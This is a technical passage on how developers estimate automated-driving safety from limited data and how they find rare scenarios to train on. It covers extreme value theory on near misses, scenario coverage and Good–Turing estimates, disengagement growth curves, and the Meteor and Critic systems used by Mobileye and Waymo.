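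Bishop and colleagues use the method in a more practical way, called confidence bootstrapping. A company starts with a small fleet and uses each stretch of safe driving to predict the safety of the next, which allows it to expand the fleet. Predictions over short distances need much less evidence than predictions over long ones. With a flat prior, 10 million clean miles imply about a 91% chance that the next million will be clean, but only a 50% chance for the next 10 million. This approach suits a robotaxi service better than a single pass mark before release, though the company still has to be willing to stop expanding if its safety record worsens.

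### Extrapolating from near misses

All of these methods use only crashes, or their absence, as evidence. They leave out most of what the cars record, including near misses, which are much more common than crashes. Engineers who design sea walls have a similar problem, because they need to know how high the water will rise in a century and may have only ten years of records. They use extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the highest observed levels and extends it to higher levels that have not been observed.

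To apply this to driving, an analyst needs a number that measures how close a car came to crashing. One choice is the brake threat number, which is the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the hardest braking the car can manage. At 1, braking can no longer prevent the crash. The analyst keeps only the peaks above some threshold u and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to them. The share of those peaks that reach a higher level x is then

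(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and the shape parameter ξ determines how quickly the tail falls off. For example, if a car exceeds 0.5 once every 1,000 miles and σ is 0.05, the estimated distance between collisions is as follows.

| Shape parameter ξ | Estimated miles per collision |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 million |
| 0 | 22 million |
| −0.05 | 1 billion |
| −0.1 | Never |

Small changes in the shape of the curve, which the analyst estimates from near misses, change the answer by a factor of 20 or more. If the true value of the shape parameter ξ were 0, a million miles would provide 1,000 peaks, but sampling error alone would still leave the collision estimate uncertain by a factor of about 13 in each direction. The choice of threshold adds to the uncertainty. A low threshold includes ordinary braking that does not belong in the tail, while a high one leaves few peaks to fit.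 Åsljung says finding a suitable threshold is difficult and often relies on experience.

The results so far are encouraging for rear-end collisions. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, analyzed a field test of 250,000 kilometers (about 155,000 miles) and got estimates that were reasonable compared with crash statistics. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, used brake threat numbers from Volvo field data to estimate the time between failures, with a systematic method for choosing the threshold. However, Åsljung validated the method on human drivers because no complete ADS was available, and people and software may have different near misses before the same kind of crash.

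The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of threshold. *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2017) found that the measure significantly affected the conclusions. In his thesis, Åsljung reports that the best measures relate to the point at which a collision becomes unavoidable. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) illustrates the problem with fit. It used Waymo sensor data and checked its model against near misses that could be counted. The model predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones. This error is on the cautious side, but it occurs at the end of the curve from which the analyst extrapolates.

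*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that extreme value theory assumes a process smooth enough for its observed levels to be a guide to the unobserved ones. This assumption is the method's weak point. It is plausible for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, because braking even later would lead to a crash, but it fails for a car that doesn't recognize a fallen motorcyclist at all. If the analyst relies on the car's own perception, the brake threat number stays at zero until the impact, and a million miles of near misses with other vehicles would not reveal this danger. The long tail probably contains many failures of this kind, so extrapolation works best for the crashes that are already best understood.

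Åsljung also proposes using the method as an alarm for a fleet already in service, which doesn't require it to be right about every kind of crash. In a simulated field test with a simple cruise control function, the alarm significantly reduced the risk of keeping an unsafe function on the road, compared with counting collisions. A false alarm would delay the developer, and if the alarm missed a problem, the developer could still count collisions as before.

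## Measuring what the scenario data still lack

Near misses reveal little about dangers that a car doesn't recognize, so a developer also has to examine its recordings and estimate which situations they lack. The developer first has to divide continuous driving into types of scenario that it can count.

### Three levels of detail

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. The German project PEGASUS, in which carmakers, suppliers and researchers worked out how to test automated freeway driving, popularized this scheme. ISO 34502, the international standard for evaluating automated driving with scenarios, also goes from general descriptions to single test cases.

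| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | A description in words | A car cuts in ahead of the ADS on a freeway |
| Logical scenario | Parameters and their ranges | ADS at 40 to 70 mph, gap of 15 to 150 feet, other car 0 to 20 mph slower |
| Concrete scenario | One value for each parameter | ADS at 62 mph, gap of 40 feet, other car 12 mph slower |

In the concrete scenario, the ADS would hit the other car after 2.3 seconds if neither changed speed. The logical scenario contains 88,536 concrete scenarios in steps of 1 mph and 1 foot, and about 82 million if the steps are ten times finer. Because there are so many combinations, *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* rules out testing them all, and says that everyone involved has to accept the coverage criterion used instead.

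*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) treats the parameter ranges as the sides of a box and divides the volume already verified as safe by the volume of the whole box. This ratio is one possible criterion, but it gives every part of the box the same weight. A developer that has verified every gap from 30 to 150 feet at every speed has covered 89% of the box in the table, but the missing 11% contains the closest cut-ins.

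Replaying recorded drives is a poor substitute for choosing test cases. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that changes lanes into a gap and gets too close to another car. If the next software version keeps a longer distance, it may not change lanes at all in the same recording, and the replay then tests nothing of interest. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that developers must derive new test cases for each system. Developers still need the recordings to find out which kinds of scenario occur and what values their parameters take.

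### Waiting for the last kind

Hauer and colleagues estimate whether a list of scenario types is complete by treating it as a collection of soccer stickers. The coupon collector's problem asks how many stickers a child must draw at random to complete the set. With N equally likely types, the average is

N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

Collecting all 100 types of sticker takes an average of about 519 random draws. The last missing type alone accounts for 100 of them, because each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it.

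Some scenario types are much rarer than others, so the rarest type largely determines how much data a developer needs. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3/p observations for a 95% chance of seeing a type with probability p at least once. If the type makes up one in 10,000 observations, that is about 30,000.

Hauer and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. They take the frequencies of the known types, add a hypothetical unseen type, and simulate random draws until every type has appeared. The developer can stop collecting data once it has more observations than the simulation requires and new types have stopped appearing. In one of their examples, 99% confidence that no type as common as one in 10,000 is missing requires 46,561 observations, so 50,000 are enough. Types as rare as one in 100,000 would require about ten times as many.

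In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) tried the rule on highD, a set of drone recordings of German freeways. They trained a neural network to sort 9,841 three-second scenes into a fixed number of categories, then repeated this with more categories. The table shows how many observations each catalog needs for 95% confidence.

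| Catalog | Types | Missing type is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer and colleagues, invented highway | 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Hauer and colleagues, mostly invented city | 30 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, highD | 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, highD | 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, highD | 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

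(The 332,544 is probably an artifact of the simulation, since the rule of three gives about 300,000.)

In the first column of results, the 9,841 scenes are more than enough for 64 categories but less than a third of what 128 categories require. Finer categories are each rarer. A category that appears in only one of the 9,841 scenes has an estimated frequency of about one in 10,000, and seeing it reliably takes 30,000 observations. Roßberg and colleagues think this contradicts Hauer's finding that the number of types hardly matters, but the contradiction is smaller than it looks because Hauer's city catalog, with 15 very rare types, shows the same pattern.

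Roßberg and colleagues also found no way to choose the right number of categories. More categories described the scenes more accurately but did not improve predictions of whether a car would change lanes. They had balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping were about equally common. This helps train a network, but the frequencies in the calculation then differ from those on the road.

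According to Hauer and colleagues, the method is also limited by its assumption that observations are independent, and more driving in flat country will not reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains. Someone has to decide, too, how rare a missing scenario type must be before it can be ignored.

Another problem is that the rule adds only one hypothetical type. Suppose that 1,000 unknown types each make up one event in 10,000. After 30,000 observations, about 50 types would still be missing, and together they would account for one event in 200. Seeing all 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 99,000 observations. A developer would notice the problem because new types would keep appearing. The rate at which they appear is a better measure of what is missing.

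### Counting the kinds seen once

I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked out how to use that rate while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. If N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among n events, then

unseen share ≈ N₁/n

The reason is that an event in a log of a million would look new to someone who had seen all the others exactly when its kind occurred only once. If 120 kinds occurred once, then 120 of the million events would have looked new. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is therefore about 0.012%, or one in 8,300. The developer can make this estimate without knowing how many kinds exist.

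If 60 other kinds appeared twice, a standard approximation puts the unseen share between 0.009% and 0.015% with 95% confidence. Simple frequencies would put that share at zero because, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, they divide all of the probability among the kinds already observed.

The method can distinguish Koopman's World A, which has 1,000 kinds of hazard, from World B, which has a million. After encountering 1,000 hazards in a million miles, a fleet in World A would have seen about 368 kinds exactly once, which gives an unseen share of 37%. In World B the unseen share would be 99.9%. A developer could learn which world its data resemble long before it had fixed most of the hazards.

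Good and Turing's reasoning also extends to kinds with too few examples. The probability that the next event belongs to a kind seen exactly k times is about (k + 1) × N₍ₖ₊₁₎/n, where N₍ₖ₊₁₎ is the number of kinds seen k + 1 times. Suppose that, besides the 120 kinds seen once and the 60 seen twice, 45 kinds appeared three times, 35 four times and 30 five times. The chance that the next event belongs to a kind with fewer than five examples is then about 0.067%, or one in 1,500, more than five times the unseen share. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes a similar measure for machine learning in general and lets the developer choose the minimum number of examples. It applies the measure to sensing devices, not to driving.

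The formula assumes that events are independent draws from unchanging conditions, and fleet logs violate this assumption. If 20 cars pass the same overturned trailer in one evening, the log records 20 overturned trailers, and a kind of event that should count as seen once looks common. The formula then underestimates the unseen share. A developer can reduce the error by counting each site once per day, though events will still not be fully independent because cars in one city share its roads and weather.

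If the unseen share of events is 0.012%, and each car drives 200 miles a day and meets one event per mile, a fleet of 4,488 cars would at first meet about 108 events of new kinds a day. Most would probably be harmless, but the formula does not distinguish them from the harmful ones.

### Checking the values within each kind

A list of scenario types can be complete even if the data on one type are thin. A developer may have recorded thousands of cut-ins and still not know how often the gap is under 20 feet. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes the usual procedure, in which analysts break the recordings into elementary events, represent each event with a few parameters and estimate how often each parameter value occurs.

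In 2019 Erwin de Gelder of the Dutch institute TNO and his colleagues proposed a test of whether such an estimate has settled. They fit a smooth curve to the observed values and estimate its expected squared distance from the true curve, added up over all values. The developer stops collecting data when this error is small enough. Kernel density estimation, a common method, places a small bump on each data point and adds the bumps together. Its error falls as n^(−4/(4+d)) for n observations and d parameters, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 18 times as much data with one parameter, 100 times with four and 1,000 times with eight.

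This test is therefore practical only for scenarios described with a few parameters. The error also depends mostly on common values. If one cut-in in 1,000 has a gap under 15 feet, the curve could be wrong by a factor of two there and the total error would hardly change. The distribution can therefore appear to have converged when its estimate for the most dangerous cut-ins is still unreliable.

In de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder himself gives another drawback, which is that the 2019 measure can never reach 100%. The 2024 paper proposes four metrics that can. The tag-based metric uses a set L of tags, such as "night" or "truck ahead", and a set C of scenario categories, and requires n examples of every combination:

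coverage = [sum over all tags and categories of min(n, number of examples)] / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

The cap at n stops a surplus in one cell from hiding a shortage in another. The table shows an invented data set.

| Category | Day | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | 900 | 300 | 60 |
| Closed lane | 40 | 4 | 0 |

With n = 1, coverage is 5/6, or 83%, because only closed lanes in rain are missing. It falls to 73% with n = 10 and 51% with n = 100, so a coverage figure means little unless n is stated. The metric also misses combinations of three or more conditions, such as a closed lane on a rainy night, as a test of pairs does.

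The other three metrics measure whether the scenarios account for everything in the recordings:

- Time-based coverage is the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario.
- Actor-based coverage is the share of relevant road users who appear in at least one scenario.
- Actor-over-time coverage is the average share of the time a road user is relevant, for instance close to the car, during which some scenario includes that road user.

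These three metrics can reveal categories that the analysts forgot but not situations that nobody recorded, so one uneventful hour of driving could score 100% on all of them.

De Gelder and colleagues tried the metrics on highD, which contains more than 40,000 kilometers of driving. Using 10 scenario categories and 18 tags, they extracted over 200,000 scenarios, with at least 10 examples of every combination of tag and category. Time-based coverage was about 75%. The rest of the time, no vehicle was doing anything the categories described, or no other vehicle was nearby. Adding a category for no vehicle ahead raised coverage to 100%.

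### Growth curves

Engineers have long used reliability-growth models to predict how fast a program will improve as they find and fix its faults. They fit a curve to the number of failures found so far, and its slope is the current failure rate. The public data for automated driving are the disengagements, or handovers of control to the safety driver, that California requires companies to report from testing.

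Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, compared two curves on the early records of Waymo and Cruise. The Gompertz curve levels off at a fixed total of failures. The Musa–Okumoto curve never does, and after m miles it predicts

μ(m) = (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θm)

failures, where λ₀ is the initial failure rate and θ sets how quickly the rate declines. Late in testing, the rate under this curve halves each time the mileage doubles. Musa–Okumoto fitted both companies better. When Merkel fitted it to the first two-thirds of the months, it predicted somewhat too few of Waymo's later disengagements and somewhat too many of Cruise's.

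Choosing between the curves means assuming either that failures level off at a fixed total, so the developer eventually finds nearly all of them, as in World A, or that there are always more to find. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, fitted several curves to four companies' disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019. For Waymo, Gompertz, which levels off, and Musa–Okumoto, which doesn't, fitted almost equally well, with scores of 2769.70 and 2769.78 on a measure where lower is better. Two years and 2.7 million miles were therefore not enough to show whether Waymo's failures would level off.

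Hong later analyzed the same records again with other colleagues. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, estimated each company's monthly trend and accounted for disengagements' tendency to cluster.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.71 million | 0.083 | −2%, could be zero |
| Cruise | 1.28 million | 0.120 | −7% |
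| Pony AI | 191,000 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 0.593 | +1%, could be zero |

Hong and colleagues concluded that Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per 1,000 miles over the two years. In the later analysis, Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as expected under a Poisson model, and the decline was too small to distinguish from chance. Pony AI's improvement is clearer, but in the first 200 days all of its events came from two cars that drove very little.

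Analyzing disengagements separately by cause is more informative than fitting one curve to all of them. In *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) found that software-related disengagements in one group of Waymo's San Francisco cars fell considerably after about six months, while perception-related ones did not improve. The standard model fitted the software data too poorly for a forecast. The researchers had no record of software versions, so they could not link the improvement to any particular fix.

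Disengagement counts are a poor measure of danger. A cautious safety driver disengages more often than a relaxed one, and the counts omit hazardous behavior that nobody interrupted, as Pan and colleagues point out. A reliability growth model's predictions also don't reflect a bad update until the next failure, so *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) considers such models unsuitable for proving that serious failures are very rare. The researchers applied eight of these models to 528 Waymo disengagements and got conflicting predictions until they corrected each model for its past errors. The best estimate was then a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement, which is useful for planning tests.

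Developers would learn more about the long tail by fitting the curves to first encounters with new kinds of situations. The slope of that curve is the unseen share multiplied by the number of events per mile, so developers can use it to check the Good–Turing estimate. None of these studies had data on first encounters.

### What ISO 21448 asks for

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken. The car that drove into the San Antonio flood is an example. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behavior. Known hazardous scenarios need a fix. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to address, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the standard's explicit treatment of them as the original part of its approach.

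The developer looks for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unfamiliar sign, that expose a weakness in the system. It fixes the weakness, adds the scenario to its catalog and searches again, so the set of unknown hazardous scenarios should shrink with each round. According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), clause 11 requires the developer to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires monitoring in service to check the estimate of that risk and find new risks.

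The measurements above cover only part of the remaining risk. Suppose a car meets one event per mile and 0.012% of events are of kinds it has not seen. If it mishandles one in 50 of these unseen events, and one in 100 of the mishandled events injures somebody, they cause 0.024 injuries per million miles. If it mishandles half of them and one in ten of those injures somebody, they cause 6 per million miles, more than the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. How the system handles unseen events therefore accounts for almost all of the difference between a negligible risk and an unacceptable one.

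A developer can estimate the share of events that are both new and mishandled from the kinds that appeared once, because each of them was new when the car met it. If the system mishandled 3 of these 120 kinds, the share is about 3 in a million. If it mishandled none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 in a million. The estimate holds only if the software stayed the same while the fleet collected the log, and if nobody had already trained the system on those kinds.

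*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that, if the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios could be too expensive. The developer would then need a system that handles new situations better, or a narrower ODD.

### When 100% hides a gap

All of these figures depend on the choice of categories. If a developer puts every event into a single category called "driving", its unseen share is zero and its coverage is 100%. If it describes the same events down to the color of each car, nearly every event is unique and the unseen share is close to 100%. Useful categories lie somewhere in between and should group situations that call for the same response.

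The highD results show that a dataset can get a full score and still lack a whole dimension. The 18 tags describe vehicle types, positions, speeds and maneuvers, but not weather or light, and the drones recorded only by day in calm, sunny weather. Every combination of tag and category had 10 examples, but none of them showed a wet road at night. ISO 34502 treats difficulties of perception and vehicle control separately from those caused by traffic, which at least makes it harder to overlook an entire group.

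A developer's coverage score falls when it adds a tag it had been missing. If it has full coverage on ten tags and adds an eleventh, "view blocked", for which it has no examples, its coverage drops to 91% although the data are the same. A manager who rewards rising coverage therefore gives engineers a reason not to look for new tags.

Tags chosen in advance also miss any scenario that none of them describes, as Roßberg and colleagues note. Learned categories depend less on experts, but the network can only separate scenes by what its input contains. Their network received the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so it could not have found a category for fog.

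*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) adds that there is no objective boundary between known and unknown scenarios, since a scenario in one company's catalog may be unknown to its competitors or to another team in the same company. The review also points out that one missing element is enough to show that a catalog is incomplete. It found missing elements in every method it examined that covered all the levels of scenario description it considered.

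Rarity is also a poor guide to difficulty. Abrecht and colleagues describe a car that meets an unfamiliar sign requiring it to stop. Mistaking it for another sign that also means stop does no harm. Their example of electric scooters is more worrying. Detectors trained before scooters became common would generally label the rider a pedestrian, which may be good enough at walking pace but could badly mislead a car that has to predict where a rider at 15 mph will be in two seconds. Common objects can be difficult too, as when Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses.

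*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that practitioners extend their scenario sets with road data and generated cases but have no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient. Some of them also doubted that the generated scenarios were realistic.

A developer can make its coverage percentage harder to misread by publishing the categories, the tags and the required number of examples alongside it. It can inspect events that fit no category before creating a catch-all for them. After each incident in service, it can also check whether the existing tags could describe what happened. If four of the last 20 incidents needed a new tag, the catalog is missing important dimensions, even if its coverage score is high.

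## Finding and collecting the rare cases

A developer that knows what kinds of situations are missing from its data can wait for them on the road, search its existing recordings for them, stage them or generate them. It then has to use these scenes to change how its cars drive without making anything else worse, which is often harder than finding them.

### The working loop

Suppose a developer wants 300 scenes of an officer directing traffic by hand, as in the table of minimums, and its cars meet one such officer every 10,000 miles. Ten test cars driving 200 miles a day would need about four years to collect the scenes. A fleet of 4,488 would need less than four days, but it would still drive 3 million miles, or about 100,000 hours at 30 mph, which is too much video for people to watch.

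Onboard software saves a stretch of recording only when a rule, called a trigger, fires. Simple triggers respond to hard braking, a swerve or a safety driver taking over. Others respond to conflicting sensor results, for instance when the camera detects an object and the lidar, which measures distances with laser light, does not. To find police officers directing traffic, the trigger might be a person in a high-visibility vest standing inside a junction with one arm raised.

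False alarms are the main problem. If the trigger catches 90% of officers but fires wrongly once every 100 miles, on road workers or people hailing taxis, then 10,000 miles produce 0.9 real scenes and 100 false ones. Collecting 300 real scenes would take about 3.3 million miles and produce 33,000 false ones, and a person who spent two minutes on each would need 1,100 hours to discard them. A developer can reduce this work by running a larger, slower model over the clips before anyone looks at them.

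A trigger that depends on detecting a person can't fire if the car's software misses that person. Shadow running partly solves this problem. The car runs a second version of the driving software, which receives the same sensor data but controls nothing, and saves the moments when that version would have acted differently from whoever is driving. This method doesn't need a list of situations to look for, but many of the disagreements it finds are not errors. The recording also shows only how traffic responded to what the car actually did, not what would have happened if it had made the other choice.

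Developers sometimes realize that a situation is important only after recording it, and then they have to search their old recordings. A common method converts each clip into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that clips with similar content get similar numbers. An engineer can then type a description of an officer waving cars through a red light and get the closest matches. Motional built a similar tool, Omnitag, which searches audio, video and lidar data, according to Tech Brew.

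People or larger models then label the clips with what the network should learn, such as where the officer is, what the signal means and what the car should have done. The developer sets some clips aside for testing and retrains the network on the others, sampling these situations more often than they occur on the road. The developer also runs regression tests, which check that the new version still handles the situations earlier versions handled. It usually releases the new version to part of the fleet first. Waymo took 12 days to spread its 2025 school-bus fix to all its affected cars. The process starts again with new recordings from the updated cars.

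### How much the search keeps

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset of rare situations for end-to-end driving. The dataset contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds, each with video from eight cameras. The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, although that many 20-second clips would add up to about 22.

The search combined rules with a vision-language model, which can interpret images and answer in text. In a test of its yield on 6.39 million miles of recent driving, it kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those, leaving roughly 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the total.

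The 0.03% is the share of all driving that the whole search kept, about one mile in 3,100, so a car that drives 200 miles a day would cover such a mile about every two weeks. Individual kinds of situation within that share can be far rarer. The rules cover 11 categories and pick out situations such as people in uniform directing traffic, cyclists losing control, flooded roads and open car doors on narrow streets. For one category, Google's Gemini searches for clips that contain particular unusual objects.

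Most of the rules work on labels that Waymo's software produced automatically, so they are likely to miss objects that the software didn't detect. Xu and colleagues checked that their clips were unusual by using Gemini to score several public datasets for rarity from 0 to 100. The rarest tenth of Waymo's clips averaged about 93, and the set scored above the others throughout. This is good evidence that the scenes are unusual by a general-purpose model's rating, but a driving system trained on millions of miles might handle some of them easily and fail on scenes that Gemini would score low.

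The labelling is unusually careful. A reviewer watches the clip and picks the earliest moment when the critical event is visible. Software proposes up to 64 paths the car could take from there and narrows them to about a dozen, from which the reviewer chooses three. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses two for being unsafe, illegal or slow to react, and one for needless braking or poor progress. A model's path gets the full rating of a reviewed path if it stays close enough to it, and otherwise

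score = rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the model's distance from the reviewed path divided by the allowed distance. At speeds above about 25 mph, the allowed distance after three seconds is 1 meter sideways and 4 meters along the road. A path 1.5 meters to the side of a perfect one therefore drops from 10 points to about 3, which the metric raises to its minimum of 4. Because three paths have ratings, a model can score well without copying the recorded driver. That deals with the problem that several responses may be right, at least in testing. The training clips still contain only the path the car took.

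Training on the rare clips raised a simple model's score on an internal test from 7.14 to 7.22, and using all the cameras raised it to 7.30. The training set has only 2,037 clips, so a small gain isn't surprising. Poutine, the highest-scoring model that Xu and colleagues describe, reached 7.99 on the public test after further training with this same score as its reward, so it may have partly learned what the metric favors.

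Motional's comparable dataset is much larger. *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026) describes 20,000 clips, totalling 105 hours, taken from 10,000 hours of human driving in Pittsburgh, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Singapore. Models and people worked together to select the clips and check them. The clips fall into four groups: unexpected behaviour by pedestrians and other unprotected road users, unexpected behaviour by vehicles, difficult conditions, and unfamiliar objects. Their 247,000 annotations cover where things are, why a decision is right and what would have happened otherwise. Motional released the first part of the dataset in June 2026 and planned to release the rest in August.

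nuReasoning kept 1% of the driving it drew on, about 30 times Waymo's share. Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, had said in January that less than 1% of the data the fleet collects is "helpful", in Tech Brew's account. The difference from Waymo probably has more to do with where each company drew the line than with their streets. Motional's list includes heavy signage, reflections and poor light, which any city driver meets daily. A yield is therefore a poor measure of how rare hard situations are, and it should fall as the system improves, since another thousand cut-ins are no help to a system that already handles them.

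Most older public datasets were not designed to capture rare events. Xu and colleagues point out that NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, filters an existing collection, and that CoVLA, which pairs video with captions, was built for general variety. Waymo and Motional both chose their clips largely by predefined categories, so their datasets share the weakness of fixed tags.

### Mobileye's Meteor

Mobileye starts from the system's failures. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want to separate finding a kind of failure from fixing it, because their theorem suggests that ordinary training hardly responds to rare errors. Meteor, an AI agent, finds these kinds of failure in four steps.

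1. It examines a failure and writes a hypothesis about the cause. In Mobileye's example, the model underrates people whose head or legs are hidden, for instance by bulky clothing.
2. It turns the hypothesis into searches, such as "torso visible, no legs" or "feet hidden by car hood".
3. It retrieves the matching scenes, ranks them and runs the driving model on the most informative ones. If the error is significantly worse than average, Meteor accepts the hypothesis.
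4. It sends those scenes to training. Where real footage is too scarce, it also generates variations.

The searches cover millions of hours of driving. A vision-language model has already described each clip in about 120 words and scored the clip for visibility, rarity and complexity.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua express the goal as a game between the agent and the network:

minimize over θ, maximize over s: E[ℓ(θ)] over variations of s

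Here θ is the network's parameters, ℓ is its error on one example and s is a class of scenario that the agent can name. The agent looks for the class with the highest average error, and training then reduces that error. Averaging within the class matters because the data is noisy. Boosting, which gives extra weight to examples a model gets wrong, can perform badly if one of those examples is mislabeled. The invented numbers below show how the objectives differ.

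| Class of scene | How common | Failure rate within the class | Failures per million scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Cones close a lane | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 2 |
| Fallen motorcyclist facing traffic | 1 in a million | 90% | 0.9 |
| Variations of one mislabeled clip | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.001 |

Ordinary training minimizes the total of the last column, so cut-ins influence it most. A method that looks for the single worst example would select the mislabeled clip, because the model's output completely disagrees with the label. Mobileye's objective selects the motorcyclist, because the model keeps failing on that case when the details change.

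The objective doesn't account for how often a class occurs or how much harm it does. In the table, lane closures cause twice as many failures as fallen motorcyclists, but the agent would turn to lane closures only after the failure rate for motorcyclists had fallen below 2%. Mobileye's gallery of tail scenarios includes an airplane on the road, which probably shouldn't take priority over school buses. A developer would have to combine the method with something like the minimums for each situation, which use exposure and severity.

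Meteor's test of a hypothesis can also mistake the cause of an error. People with hidden legs are harder for any model to detect, so a higher error than average does not show that the hidden legs are the cause. A fairer comparison would use people whose legs are visible, at the same distance and in the same light. If the "most informative" scenes are those with the largest errors, the test will tend to confirm whatever the agent proposes. Neither of Mobileye's posts on Meteor reports how much it improved a driving model.

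Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) explains that Meteor leaves out "black swans", combinations so unusual that nobody could realistically train on them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that the tail "is huge, but it is enumerable" with the right tools. Ed Olson of May Mobility opposes trying to collect every edge case and compares this to collecting Pokémon. The two sides may be closer than they sound, because a single class such as "person partly hidden" covers a vast number of separate cases. Whether the classes themselves run out is again the question of World A and World B. Counting the new classes Meteor finds each month would help to answer it.

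### Waymo's Critic

Waymo also finds failures with an AI model called the Critic, which reviews driving on the road and in simulation and flags behavior it classifies as undesirable. According to Waymo, it checks safety, compliance with traffic law, and comfort, such as how smoothly the car takes a turn. It reviews millions of road miles a week, which lets engineers focus on the hardest cases. Waymo says it uses a separate model because the driving software would otherwise be "grading its own homework".

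Waymo also has a separate onboard safety check that can reject a planned path before the car follows it. The Critic helps with data collection by finding the few mistakes in a vast number of otherwise uneventful miles. It evaluates driving against a general standard of good driving, so it doesn't need a trigger for each kind of mistake.

The Critic is independent only if it doesn't repeat the driving software's errors. If both mistake a school bus with flashing lights for an ordinary parked bus, the Critic won't flag the car for passing it. The Critic has some advantage because it reviews the whole scene afterward, including children who appear ten seconds later. Waymo has not published how many mistakes the Critic misses. The company could estimate this by comparing the Critic's list with violations that outsiders recorded, such as the list from Austin's school buses.

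### Where the recordings come from

Each source of scenes leaves something out, and a developer that relies on one source will inherit its gaps.

| Source | What it captures well | What it distorts or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised customer cars | Very many miles, in every kind of place | Drivers step in before a mistake develops; short uploads and fewer sensors |
| Test drivers | Full sensor recordings, on routes the developer chooses | Small mileage; drivers take over early; planned routes repeat the planners' assumptions |
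| Driverless fleets | What the system does when nobody steps in | Only conditions inside the ODD; the public bears the risk |
| Staged scenes | Dangerous or rare events on demand, with known right answers | Little surrounding traffic; people behave as instructed |
| Generated video | Unlimited changes of light, weather and position | Errors in physics and sensor data; few surprises the generator hasn't learned |

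Customer cars collect driving data on the largest scale. Mobileye receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, and Tesla's cars have driven billions of miles under driver supervision. But when a customer brakes for a school bus because the car seems slow to react, the developer has to guess what the car would have done if the customer hadn't braked.

Data from a driverless fleet answers that question directly but covers little outside the ODD. Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways in November, so they no longer record closed freeway lanes. Waymo's public dataset combines automated and manual driving, so each partly fills the gaps in the other.

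Generated video is the newest source. Mobileye's simulator, Genario, takes a failure that Meteor has confirmed and recreates it in photorealistic video, then varies the obstacle, the road layout, the glare or the snow. This is a good way to teach a detector to recognize debris at night as well as by day. It works less well when the danger comes from how people behave, because the generator can only produce behavior similar to what it has learned. A network could also learn to recognize the generator's artifacts, so the developer should check any improvement on real scenes. Developers also use generated worlds for testing, where errors in realism have different consequences.

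### The school buses

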